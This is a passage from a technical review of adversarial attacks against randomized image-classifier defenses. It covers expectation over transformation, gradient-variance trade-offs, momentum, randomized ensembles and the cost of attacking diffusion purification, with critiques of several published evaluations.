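One of the five defenses in the table, k-winners-take-all, is not random. In an ordinary network, each neuron in a layer passes on its output if the output is positive. With this defense, only the k neurons with the largest outputs in a layer pass them on, and the rest are set to zero. (This k is fixed and unrelated to the number of attack steps.) A tiny change to the picture can alter which neurons pass on their outputs, and the loss then jumps.

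The analysis in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* started with PGD-400, which used ten times as many steps as the defense's original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. A plot along a random direction showed that this happened because the loss was roughly flat over very short distances and jumped in between. Each gradient therefore described only one small plateau and gave no indication of the jumps that mattered.

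The successful attack therefore added its own randomness. It drew normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, computed the gradient at the image plus the noise and at the image minus the noise, and averaged 20,000 such gradients per step. The average approximates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which slopes where the original loss is flat. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for a network with ordinary training and 0.16% for one with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). The defense's designers had claimed 13.1% and 50.0%, respectively.

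The released code used fewer gradients than the description implied. According to Gao and colleagues, it used 100 draws per step from the first step, 1,000 from the 20th and 20,000 from the 40th. Over 100 steps, this comes to about 1.24 million gradients per picture instead of 2 million, with 98% of them in the last 61 steps. The 100,000 in the table assumes 1,000 draws at every step. The single-gradient attack used about a thirtieth as many gradients as the full schedule and still reached 98.4%.

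Increasing the number of draws per step during the attack makes sense when the step size is fixed. Early on, the expected gradient is usually large, so a rough estimate is enough. As the loss approaches its maximum, the expected gradient shrinks but the noise does not, so the attacker needs more draws to get the signs right. By the √m rule, going from 100 to 20,000 draws has roughly the same effect as shortening the steps 14-fold. An attacker could shrink the steps instead, without taking more draws per step.

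Gao and colleagues compared how quickly attacks with and without EOT converged on this defense. Accuracy fell much faster per step with EOT, but PGD with one draw and a small step size followed almost the same curve as EOT with a larger step size when accuracy was plotted against the total number of gradients. This result is closer to what the bound predicts than any of their other experiments.

### Why usable defenses may have little noise left

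Random transformations make a classifier less accurate, so defenders usually train it on transformed pictures until it classifies them well. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. A classifier is invariant to a random transformation if its prediction is the same for every random version of a picture. With perfect invariance, attacking the defended classifier is the same as attacking the undefended one.

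They prove the trade-off for a problem with a single input number. The two classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and variance 1, and the classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. It is right 84.1% of the time, and 59.4% of those correct answers stay correct when an attacker can shift the number by up to 1. The defense adds random noise with mean 1 and variance 1.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive |
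|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Noise added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| As above, with a vote over very many predictions | 84.1% | 59.4% |

One passage of the appendix gives 67.7% instead of 70.4%, but the formula yields 70.4%. Each change that restores accuracy also reduces robustness, and with enough votes both return to their original levels.

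Real networks showed the same effect. On CIFAR-10, with smoothing noise of standard deviation 0.25, the targeted attack (PGD-100 with EOT-20) succeeded on 1.1% of images before the network had learned to handle the noise and on 29.5% afterwards. Accuracy without an attack rose from 14.7% to 77.9%. Guessing would give 10%, so the network was too inaccurate to be useful when it was more robust.

This probably also affects the choice of m. If training makes predictions agree more across draws, the gradients are likely to agree more too, which lowers r and reduces the benefit of EOT. Gao and colleagues noticed that networks trained on stronger noise gave smoother perturbations even without EOT. But EOT still helped against the network in the smoothing experiment with standard deviation 0.5, which had also been trained this way.

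### Two evaluations that found no gain

In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) propose a defense that adds noise to a layer inside the network and takes a vote over 100 predictions. They kept PGD at 100 steps and raised the number of draws per step, so EOT-100 used a hundred times as many gradients as the basic attack. The table shows adversarial accuracy without the defense's option to reject uncertain images.

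| Attack | Gradients per picture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-100 | 100 | 54.0% | 29.2% |
| with EOT-10 | 1,000 | 54.4% | 30.2% |
| with EOT-50 | 5,000 | 54.6% | 30.0% |
| with EOT-100 | 10,000 | 54.6% | 30.1% |

If anything, averaging made the attack slightly weaker. The differences on CIFAR-10 are too small to matter, since another PGD-100 run in the same paper left 54.6% accuracy. PGD-1,000 also left about 54.6%, so more steps did not help either. A single sample per step seems to estimate the gradient precisely enough for this attack, probably because training penalizes the network when its predictions with noise differ from those without.

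Changing the objective did help, as an ensemble of six attacks with different loss functions lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 51.0%. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that the gradients of standard attacks are reliable for their defense. That seems right for a network trained to give consistent answers, but the result is weak evidence about defenses with larger transformations.

EOT did worse still when the defense could reject pictures. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the accepted pictures was 47.8% under plain PGD and about 54% under all three versions with EOT. An attack that only raises the average loss doesn't account for which pictures the defense will reject, so it may not test such a defense well.

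The second negative result is much weaker evidence. In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched parts of AutoAttack, including EOT, on and off. AutoAttack is a standard package that runs four attacks in sequence. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and three adversarially trained networks, switching EOT on changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points. On a fourth network, which used k-winners-take-all, the change ranged from −0.7 to +1.0 points. They describe the benefit as marginal.

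Their counts, which include every forward and backward pass, suggest that the attack did not average gradients. On the first network, the opening attack needed 196 passes per picture without EOT and 197 with it. Averaging even two gradients per step would have nearly doubled that number. They do not specify a transformation or a number of samples, and they explain that without EOT the gradient starts at zero before the first iteration. The EOT setting may therefore have controlled only the calculation of the first gradient.

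Even real repetition would not have changed the results on the three adversarially trained networks, because they give the same gradient every time unless the attacker adds a random transformation. On the fourth, a k-winners-take-all network, AutoAttack's gradient attacks reached about 76% success, and adding a search method that uses no gradients raised this to about 86%. The attack that averaged over thousands of noisy copies had reduced the accuracy of other k-winners-take-all networks to almost zero. The study by Melis and colleagues can help attackers decide which of AutoAttack's four attacks to run, but it does not test EOT.

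### When every repetition costs a query

Some attackers can't compute a model's gradients and can only send it images and read its scores. They also have to choose between more samples per step and more steps, because each query they repeat to average out noise is one they can't use to test a different change to the image.

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on networks that add noise to their hidden layers. Three attacks were used, each repeating every query m times and averaging the outputs. NES estimates the gradient from the scores of many random variations of the picture. Square changes random square regions and keeps a change if the measured loss improves. SignHunt flips the signs of parts of the perturbation according to the measured effect. The table gives adversarial accuracy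 on CIFAR-10 in percent, and every column counts the repetitions toward the total.

| Attack | ResNet50, 1,000 queries, m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 | VGG19, 10,000 queries, m = 1 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 54.5 | 45.1 | 37.3 | 58.4 | 23.1 |
| SignHunt | 35.1 | 17.3 | 21.5 | 42.4 | 17.0 |
| NES | 91.8 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 86.0 |

Repeating queries made Square and SignHunt much more effective, even though it meant fewer updates. On the smaller budget, SignHunt did best with 5 repetitions and worse with more. NES became weaker with each added repetition.

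The difference probably comes from how each attack uses noisy measurements. NES adds up many small measurements in different directions, so their errors partly cancel, just as they do over successive PGD steps. Measuring a new direction averages out noise as well as repeating an old one, and it also provides new information. Square and SignHunt use measurements to decide whether to keep a change, and noise can make them keep one that weakens the attack. More queries do not necessarily correct such mistakes. With m = 1, SignHunt left VGG19 at 43.2% after 1,000 queries and at 42.4% after 10,000.

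Nguyen and colleagues also derive the probability that an attacker makes the wrong choice, which rises with the ratio of the defense's noise to the size of the attacker's trial changes. Averaging m outputs reduces the noise variance by a factor of m, but larger trial changes also lower the ratio, without requiring more queries. Raising the Square attack's size setting from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the accuracy of VGG19 with noise in its hidden layers from 65.8% to 54.9%. Changes that are too large make the attack's approximations worse, and accuracy under the NES attack sometimes rose again.

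How much EOT appears to help in such tests depends heavily on how the evaluator limits queries. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) tests m = 1, 5 and 10, first with a limit of 10,000 queries in total and then with a limit of 10,000 × m. It concludes that EOT can raise the success rate but lowers query efficiency. Under the second limit, however, the attack with m = 10 may use 100,000 queries, so a higher success rate does not show that repeating queries works better than using them to try new changes.

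## Lowering gradient noise without drawing more samples

Every extra draw requires another gradient or query, so some attackers have tried to get a better direction from the draws they already have. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner did this against a tuned version of BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each copy of a picture, the defense picks 14 of 18 types of transformation, such as blurring, flipping and JPEG compression. It applies them in random order and at random strengths, skipping some at random, then averages the class probabilities over 20 copies.

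The defense classified 89.0% of unaltered pictures correctly. With ε = 16/255 and 10 draws per step, standard EOT reduced this to 70.8%, while the best attack that Sitawarin and colleagues found reduced it to 6.3%. On CIFAR-10, the difference was much smaller, with accuracy of 33.8% under standard EOT and 29.9% under their best attack.

### Averaging before or after the loss

An attacker can average the classifier's outputs before computing the loss, instead of averaging the losses of separate draws. If p_y(t_j(x)) is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class on draw j, the two objectives with cross-entropy loss are

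$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} -\log p_y(t_j(x)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_y(t_j(x))\right)$$

The two objectives are identical for one draw but can differ greatly for more. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) argued for using the second objective to attack randomized smoothing. That defense takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, so the attacker should lower the average probability of the correct class. An attack using the first objective searches for an image that fools the underlying network under noise, and the paper reports that earlier attacks of this kind had not been effective.

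The gradient of the second objective is biased when estimated from few draws, because the expected logarithm of a small sample's average differs from the logarithm of the true average. Salman and colleagues still got their strongest attacks with this objective, and those attacks improved up to about 128 draws per step.

They also tried an unbiased estimator that uses no gradients. It multiplies each noise vector by the resulting probability of the correct class, divides by the noise variance and averages the results. This attack was weak, and they suspected high variance. A simple case supports this explanation. If the classifier switches abruptly between two classes along one direction and the picture lies exactly on the boundary, the variance ratio r is about π times the number of pixel values, or 9,650 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Even 128 draws would then give a cosine similarity of only about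 0.11 with the true gradient, so a small bias can be much less harmful than a large variance.

Sitawarin and colleagues, like *Stochastic Security*, averaged the raw scores, before the classifier converts them to probabilities. Their linear loss is

$$\max_{c \neq y} F_c - F_y, \qquad F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(t_j(x))$$

where F_c is the average score of class c. They describe its gradient estimates as unbiased, because averaging and subtraction can change places. Strictly, this holds only while the same wrong class has the highest average score, since taking a maximum is not linear.

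The three objectives weight the draws differently. For a two-class classifier, each objective's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the draws' margins (the score of the correct class minus that of the other). The table gives the weights, leaving out factors that all draws share.

| Probability of the correct class on a draw | Mean of the losses | Loss of the mean probability | Linear loss |
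|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |

The loss computed on the mean probability no longer gives extra weight to draws that the attacker has already won, but it still gives almost no weight to draws that the classifier gets right with high confidence.

Unequal weights also make averaging less effective at reducing noise. If the margin gradients are equally noisy, a weighted average is as noisy as an equal average of (Σw)² / Σw² draws. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.99 on nine draws and 0.01 on the tenth. Averaging the losses over these ten draws then gives a gradient as noisy as an equal average of about 1.2 draws.

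The table below gives adversarial accuracy on Imagenette in percent. The last two rows add techniques explained further on.

| Attack | 10 draws, 50 steps | 10 draws, 200 steps | 10 draws, 800 steps | 200 steps, 5 draws | 200 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOT, mean of the losses | 82.3 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 74.8 | 74.5 | 76.1 |
| Loss of the mean probability | 82.4 | 71.1 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 68.5 |
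| Linear loss | 80.7 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 70.7 | 66.6 | 62.5 |
| Linear loss, skip gradients | 80.1 | 63.8 | 51.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 59.6 |
| Linear loss, momentum boosting | 78.5 | 72.7 | 65.3 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 71.1 |

Two columns have the same setting, 10 draws and 200 steps, yet their results differ by up to 1.2 points, so the slight rise for EOT at 20 draws is probably noise. Quadrupling the number of draws clearly did not help EOT, but it lowered accuracy under the linear loss by 8.2 points.

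More steps also strengthened the attack with the linear loss. Going from 200 to 800 steps lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, or about 4 points per doubling. Doubling the draws lowered it by about the same amount, so in this range extra gradients helped roughly equally whether they were used for steps or draws. Between 50 and 200 steps, each doubling lowered accuracy by about 7 points, so an attacker with little compute should add steps first.

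The linear loss also did better than the loss of the mean probability, which exactly matches how the defense makes its prediction. Sitawarin and colleagues introduced averaged scores to avoid the vanishing gradients that probabilities cause. An objective that is easier to optimize can apparently work better than one that matches the defense.

### Sharing one order of transformations

Standard EOT, in the top row of the table, also differs from the other attacks by drawing a new order of transformations for every sample. In the others, Sitawarin and colleagues used one order for all samples in a step and varied only the transformations' strengths and which ones to skip. This change alone reduced adversarial accuracy under EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%. It also saves time, because a computer can apply each transformation to the whole batch at once.

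The table therefore can't show how much of the linear loss's advantage over EOT comes from the loss itself. EOT with a shared order reached a lower accuracy than the linear loss did after 800 steps, although the runs may have had different lengths. Comparing the linear loss with the loss of the mean probability better isolates the effect of the loss, since both used a shared order.

Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower variance, which fell from 0.97 to 0.94 on their measure of spread among signed gradients, at the price of some bias. But that measure compares the samples in a step only with each other. Split the total variance V into V_w, the variance among samples with the same order, and V_b, the variance between the average gradients of different orders. The expected squared error of the step's average gradient is

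$$\frac{V_b + V_w}{m} \;\text{ with fresh orders}, \qquad V_b + \frac{V_w}{m} \;\text{ with a shared order}$$

With more than one sample, sharing therefore makes the step a noisier estimate of the expected gradient over all orders, even though the samples' gradients are more similar to each other. Something other than a less noisy estimate must have made the attack stronger.

One possibility is that some orders produce much larger gradients than others. If an attacker averages over ten orders, the largest gradient can determine most of the signs of the average. When all the samples in a step share one order, taking the sign limits how far that order can move any pixel value in that step. The attack would then average over orders across steps, with roughly equal weights. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test this, but an evaluator could do so by drawing a fresh order for each sample and scaling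 the gradients to the same length before averaging them.

### Skip connections

A residual network consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input. In each block, a branch computes the correction and a skip connection carries the input past the branch unchanged. Gradients flow back along both routes. The skip gradient method multiplies the gradient from each branch by a constant, here 0.5, so a gradient that passes through three branches is scaled by one eighth, and the total is no longer the true gradient of the loss.

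Sitawarin and colleagues borrowed this technique from transfer attacks. They treat a defense with random transformations as an infinite ensemble of models, of which the attacker sees only a few at each step. They argue that skip connections preserve simple image features that many of these models use, so the models' gradients are more similar. The technique lowered adversarial accuracy in every setting they tried, from 66.1% to 63.8% at 200 steps and from 58.3% to 51.7% at 800 steps.

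Two other transfer techniques didn't help. Ignoring the network's nonlinear activations on the backward pass left accuracy at 70.6% after 200 steps, and a targeted version of the linear loss left it at 68.7%.

### Momentum as averaging over steps

Momentum averages gradients from different steps. The attacker keeps a running sum, the velocity, and moves along it:

$$v^{i} = \mu v^{i-1} + \hat{G}^{i}$$

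where Ĝⁱ is the gradient estimate at step i and μ is a constant between 0 and 1. A gradient from s steps ago has weight μˢ. If the expected gradient has hardly changed over the recent steps, the velocity is eventually as precise as an equal average of (1 + μ)/(1 − μ) gradients. That is 3 gradients for μ = 0.5, 19 for μ = 0.9 and 199 for μ = 0.99, with no extra passes through the model.

The drawback is that old gradients were computed on earlier versions of the picture. Their average age is μ/(1 − μ) steps, or 1, 9 and 99 steps for the same three constants. A high constant therefore works only if the gradient changes slowly.

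Momentum was first added to adversarial attacks to stabilize the direction of the updates and escape poor local optima, rather than to reduce gradient noise. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) used it against both white-box and black-box models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the winning team added momentum for these reasons and that the same method won both attack tracks of that contest.

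On Imagenette, this kind of momentum boosting strengthened attacks using the linear loss at 50 steps but weakened them at 200 and 800. Sitawarin and colleagues found that results with a single momentum constant depended heavily on its value, and that the best value changed with the dataset and the transformations. They therefore switched to aggregated momentum, which keeps several velocities with different momentum constants and moves along their average. Results were about the same with any number of velocities from four up.

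Their attack adds the sign of each step's gradient to the velocities, then moves the pixels by the velocities without taking the sign again. A pixel value whose gradient keeps changing sign therefore barely moves, whereas an ordinary sign step would move it by the full step size each time. But because the velocities average signs rather than gradients, skewed noise can still give them the wrong sign. Momentum also lengthens the steps by a factor of up to 1/(1 − μ) when successive signs agree, so some of its benefit may come from longer steps rather than lower noise.

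Removing parts of the full attack gave the following results.

| Attack with 10 draws per step | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 70.8% |
| Linear loss and skip gradients, no momentum | 51% |
| Aggregated momentum only | 23% |
| All three | 6.3% |

Momentum clearly contributed most. Without it, the attack did about as well as EOT with only a shared order added. Aggregated momentum alone lowered accuracy much more slowly than the full attack did. Even the full attack needed more than 1,000 steps, or over 10,000 gradients per picture, to level off. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to run attacks on random transformations for many steps, reduce variance and use accelerated optimizers.

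### A short attack with momentum and EOT

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) combines momentum with EOT in an attack called MIME. The attack takes 10 steps with 10 draws each and sets μ to 0.5, so each velocity can have as little noise as an average of up to about 30 draws. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255), MIME reduced BaRT's accuracy from 98.4% to 3.4% when the defense applied one transformation, from 95.3% to 15.0% with five, and from 92.5% to 43.5% with ten.

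Trash is Treasure is a defense that alters each picture by running an attack on a second network before the main network classifies it. An earlier EOT attack against it had succeeded on at most 20% of pictures. MIME reduced the accuracy of one version of the defense from 90.1% to 8.6%, and of another from 76.6% to 26.2%.

These results show that combining momentum with EOT works, but not how much momentum adds. Rathbun and colleagues compared MIME, which used 100 gradients, with a momentum attack that used 10 gradients per picture and an adaptive form of PGD that used 20 steps.

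MIME's formula also takes the gradient with respect to the transformed picture, not the original. Applying this gradient to the original picture amounts to BPDA with the identity function. A longer chain of transformations probably makes the gradients noisier and this approximation less accurate, and either problem could explain the weaker result on BaRT with ten transformations.

### Why AutoAttack failed on random transformations

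Sitawarin and colleagues also ran the standard version of AutoAttack with 10 draws per gradient. It left accuracy at 85.5% on Imagenette and 61.1% on CIFAR-10, so it was much weaker than ordinary EOT on both. AutoAttack's mode for randomized models, which uses 20 draws, left accuracy at 88.6% on Imagenette, barely below the accuracy without any attack.

They partly blame AutoAttack's stopping rule, which saves time by usually ending work on an image after the first misclassification. One misclassification is enough against a fixed classifier, but a randomized classifier may have made the error because of an unlucky draw. If a defense misclassifies an image 10% of the time, 22 independent checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one error. After finding one, the attack would return an image that the defense still classifies correctly nine times out of ten.

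The stopping rule can't be the whole explanation. When Sitawarin and colleagues counted an image as broken if the model misclassified it even once during the attack, standard AutoAttack still left 77.3% accuracy, more than EOT left on average over fresh draws. Noise in the loss may also contribute, because AutoAttack's main component adjusts its step size based on how the loss has changed and may shorten its steps too early.

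### Reusing random draws

When an attacker compares two measurements, using the same random draw for both can cancel much of the noise. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) shows what happens without a shared draw. Each answer from the defense comes at random from one of two similar score functions, f or f̃. The attacker queries the picture and a copy shifted by a small distance s, then divides the difference in scores by s to estimate the slope. The estimate contains the extra term

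$$\frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\,(f(x) - \tilde{f}(x))}{s}$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ are 1 if the corresponding answer came from f and 0 if it came from f̃. The term averages to zero, but it can be huge. If the two functions differ by 0.01 and s is 0.001, it equals 10 or −10 whenever the two answers come from different functions. With a shared draw, λ₁ equals λ₂ and the term disappears.

A white-box attacker can choose the model's random draws, unlike an attacker who can only query someone else's system. An ordinary backward pass already differentiates the model with those draws fixed, so its gradients don't contain this term.

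Sharing draws between steps is riskier because the attack can overfit to them. Salman and colleagues reused the same noise vectors at every step of the attacks they ran during training, because they expected this to stabilize the attack. They then trained the network on the resulting images with those same vectors added, so overfitting matters less there than in an evaluation, where the defense draws new noise for its prediction.

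A control variate lets an attacker use fresh draws and still benefit from earlier work. The attacker estimates the average gradient ḡ(x₀) accurately at a reference picture x₀ and then uses it to correct the gradient for each new draw θ:

$$G_\theta(x) - G_\theta(x_0) + \bar{g}(x_0)$$

If the gradients at the two pictures have the same variance V and a correlation ρ, the corrected gradient has variance 2(1 − ρ)V, apart from any error in ḡ. This is below V only if ρ is above ½. Because each draw requires two gradients, the method has lower variance than ordinary averaging over the same number of gradients only if ρ is above ¾. Computing the reference average ḡ takes additional compute. On a jagged loss like that of k-winners-take-all, the correlation could be too low after a single step.

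The method is more practical for a small ensemble, since the attacker can compute the average over all members exactly. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) applies this kind of variance reduction to attacks on several surrogates. Combined with one existing transfer method, its attack had a 17.3% higher average success rate against defended models than an ordinary ensemble attack. White-box success rose only slightly, from a rate already above 99%. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) attributes such transfer gains to more accurate updates and less overfitting to the surrogates.

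Lower variance doesn't always make an attack stronger. *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares four gradient-free attacks on CIFAR-10, two of which periodically used all 49,800 images in the dataset to reduce the variance of their later estimates. An attack that used only ordinary batches of up to 256 images reduced accuracy the most. The noise in these attacks came from the choice of images as well as from the gradient estimates, so the result doesn't apply directly to randomized defenses.

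Evaluators often run these techniques as separate attacks. *DRIFT* lists momentum, skip gradient and variance-tuned attacks alongside one that combines EOT with identity BPDA. On Imagenette, combining techniques reduced accuracy far more than using only some of them, so testing them separately could overstate a defense's robustness.

### Biased gradients

If BPDA's stand-ins make the gradients wrong by b on average, the expected squared error of their mean is

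$$\lVert b \rVert^2 + \frac{V}{m}$$

Once m is well above V/‖b‖², extra draws achieve almost nothing.

The original evaluation of BaRT trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and computed gradients through these networks. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this method with other ways of getting gradients, using EOT and 40 steps for each. BaRT applied ten transformations per copy, and its accuracy without an attack was about 88%. The table gives adversarial accuracy in percent.

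| Gradients through the transformations | All transformations | Differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks for most, identity for a few | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity for all | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where possible, BPDA elsewhere | 25.2 | – |
| Exact for all | – | 26.1 |

The trained networks were worse than ignoring the transformations. One reason is that an output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while cropping and enlarging a picture of 224 by 224 pixels can move its content much further. The networks were also trained on unaltered pictures, but during an attack they received pictures that other transformations had already changed. Errors also build up over a chain of ten networks. If each network's gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the exact gradient and the errors were unrelated, the final cosine similarity would be about 0.35.

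The networks imitated the outputs fairly closely, with a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel. But the attack depends on the networks' gradients, which can be wrong even when their outputs are nearly right.

For their own defense, Sitawarin and colleagues used only transformations that were differentiable or that they could replace with a smooth version on both the forward and backward passes. In JPEG compression, for example, they replaced rounding to the nearest whole number, [z], with [z] + (z − [z])³. Its slope averages ¼ between jumps, while the expected result of rounding under uniform noise has slope 1. The gradient is therefore too small but points the right way, which is often enough for an attack that uses the gradient's signs.

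### When the average loss is the wrong target

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, study a defense that picks one of a few models at random for each prediction. The attacker can compute every model's gradient and average them exactly, which gives the EOT gradient without noise or bias. They prove that PGD on the expected loss can still miss an existing adversarial example, even if all the models are linear.

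Their proof uses two models whose gradients cancel. In a one-dimensional version, the models' scores for an input x are 1 + x and 1 − x, a positive score is correct, and the defense picks each model half the time. At x = 0, both models are right. The gradients of their cross-entropy losses are about −0.27 and +0.27, so the average is zero and PGD doesn't move. But at x = 1.5, the second model's score is −0.5, which cuts the expected accuracy to 50%.

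This trap is easy to escape. At x = 0.1, the average gradient is already positive, so PGD started there would climb to a successful attack. Sampling noise also helps the attacker here. A single-gradient attack samples only one model, so it never averages the two opposite gradients and would leave the trap on its first step.

The models' gradients can also conflict without cancelling exactly. Suppose the input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the models' scores are 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂, and the attacker may move the input up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.2 from the origin. The gradients are perpendicular and equally long, so PGD from the origin moves along the diagonal between them.

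| Final input | Average loss | Average probability of the correct class | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.85), on the diagonal | 0.62 | 54% | 0 of 2 |
| (1.2, 0), against the first model only | 0.56 | 59% | 1 of 2 |

The diagonal gives the highest average loss within the budget but fools neither model. Averaging the probabilities or the scores before computing the loss would also favor the diagonal. The attacker would do better to use the whole budget against one model.

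Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore designed ARC, an attack that works through the models one at a time, starting with the one the defense picks most often. For each model, it approximates the nearest decision boundary by a plane and moves the perturbation towards that boundary, far enough to cross it if it is within reach. It keeps the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

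They tested ARC on pairs of networks in which the second had trained on adversarial examples made against the first. For one pair on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, PGD on the expected loss left 61.1% accuracy and ARC left 40.7%. A single adversarially trained network kept 45.7% under ordinary PGD, so the ensemble's apparent advantage came from the weaker attack. With ten random restarts, PGD on the expected loss left 63.0% accuracy, even though restarts can only find a higher loss.

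Even attacking only the first network would have worked better than averaging. The defense picked that network, the same adversarially trained one, about 90% of the time, so this attack would have left accuracy at no more than about 0.9 × 45.7% + 10%, or 51%, even if the second network had made no mistakes. The second network probably had much larger gradients, which would have dominated the average despite that network's low weight.

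ARC also worked on three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. When each network was equally likely to be chosen, accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the expected loss and 14.9% under ARC. But ARC computes gradients for every model at every step, and a defense that chains random transformations has far too many versions to compute gradients for them all. An attacker could run ARC on a random sample of the versions, but would need a large enough sample to tell whether a change that fools those versions also fools the rest.

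## Diffusion purification, where each sample is expensive

Resizing or blurring a picture takes far less computing than classifying it, so against most of the defenses so far, an extra draw takes about one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. Purification defenses take much more computing to attack because they send each picture through a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. The defense adds random noise and then removes it in many small steps, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. Every denoising step runs a large network, and the attacker has to account for all of the steps to compute a single gradient.

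### A precursor with 1,500 updates per draw

*Stochastic Security* purifies pictures with an energy-based model, a network U that returns low values for realistic pictures and high values for others. Starting from the attacked picture, the defense repeats the update

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(x_j) + \tau z_j$$

The update is repeated 1,500 times, with fresh normal noise z_j each time and τ = 0.01. The gradient keeps the picture realistic while the noise gradually erases the perturbation. Using 100 updates or fewer gave almost no protection.

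The defense averaged 150 draws per prediction, but the attack used only 15 per step to save computing time. When those 15 draws produced a misclassification, the evaluators rechecked it with 150 and counted a success only if the error persisted. This guards against the chance errors that can end AutoAttack too early. With 50 attack steps, one run takes up to 750 gradients and 1.1 million updates per image. Evaluating the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took about 2.5 days on four GPUs.

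The attack used BPDA with the identity function instead of differentiating through the 1,500 updates. At ε = 8/255, this lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 54.9%. More compute seemed unlikely to lower it much further, because the attack stopped improving at 20 to 30 draws per step, and in a run of 1,000 steps, most successes came within the first 50. But both checks kept the identity function, so they couldn't show how much further a better gradient would lower accuracy.

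### What one gradient costs

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, uses a diffusion model instead. It first adds all the noise at once:

$$x_N = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,z$$

For CIFAR-10, a is about 0.9. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models commonly use, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly five times a budget of 8/255. The defense then takes N = 100 denoising steps, each of the form

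$$x_{t-1} = c_t\left(x_t - d_t\,D(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t$$

where D is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture, z_t is fresh noise, and c_t, d_t and σ_t are fixed numbers. If J_t is the matrix of derivatives of one such step and h is the gradient of the loss at the purified picture, the chain rule gives the attacker's gradient:

$$\nabla_x L = \sqrt{a}\; J_N^{\top} J_{N-1}^{\top} \cdots J_1^{\top}\, h$$

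Attack time therefore grows with k × m × N. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack with 20 draws per step. At 100 attack steps, each attack in the package needs 2,000 gradients and 200,000 denoising steps per picture. One purification took 10.6 seconds on their GPU, so 2,000 in a row would take almost six hours, not counting backward passes. Processing pictures in batches is faster, but they still tested only 512 of the 10,000 test pictures.

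Memory is the other constraint, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step until the backward pass has used them. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could differentiate through at most 20 denoising steps on a GPU with 40 GB. Their published memory measurements used batches of eight images. Smaller batches leave room for longer chains, but more of the EOT draws then have to run one after another instead of in parallel, so the shortage of memory limits k and m.

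### Trading accuracy for memory

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to avoid the memory problem. It solves a second equation backwards from the final image, reconstructing the intermediate images instead of storing them, and computes the gradient along the way. Memory use stays constant however long the chain is, but the gradient is correct only if the numerical errors in the reconstruction stay small. They tested the method on a one-dimensional example with a known answer, and the error shrank as the solver took smaller steps.

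Checkpointing avoids the reconstruction errors. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) runs the purifier once and saves only the picture after each step. It then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time to recover the intermediate results needed for that step's derivative. This cut memory use more than tenfold. The gradient is exact for that random draw, up to rounding. The noise z_t is added, so it does not affect the derivative J_t once the picture entering the step is known. An attacker who saved only every tenth picture would have to replay the same noise to recompute the pictures in between.

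Rerunning each step adds a second forward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, each gradient takes about a third longer than with ordinary backpropagation.

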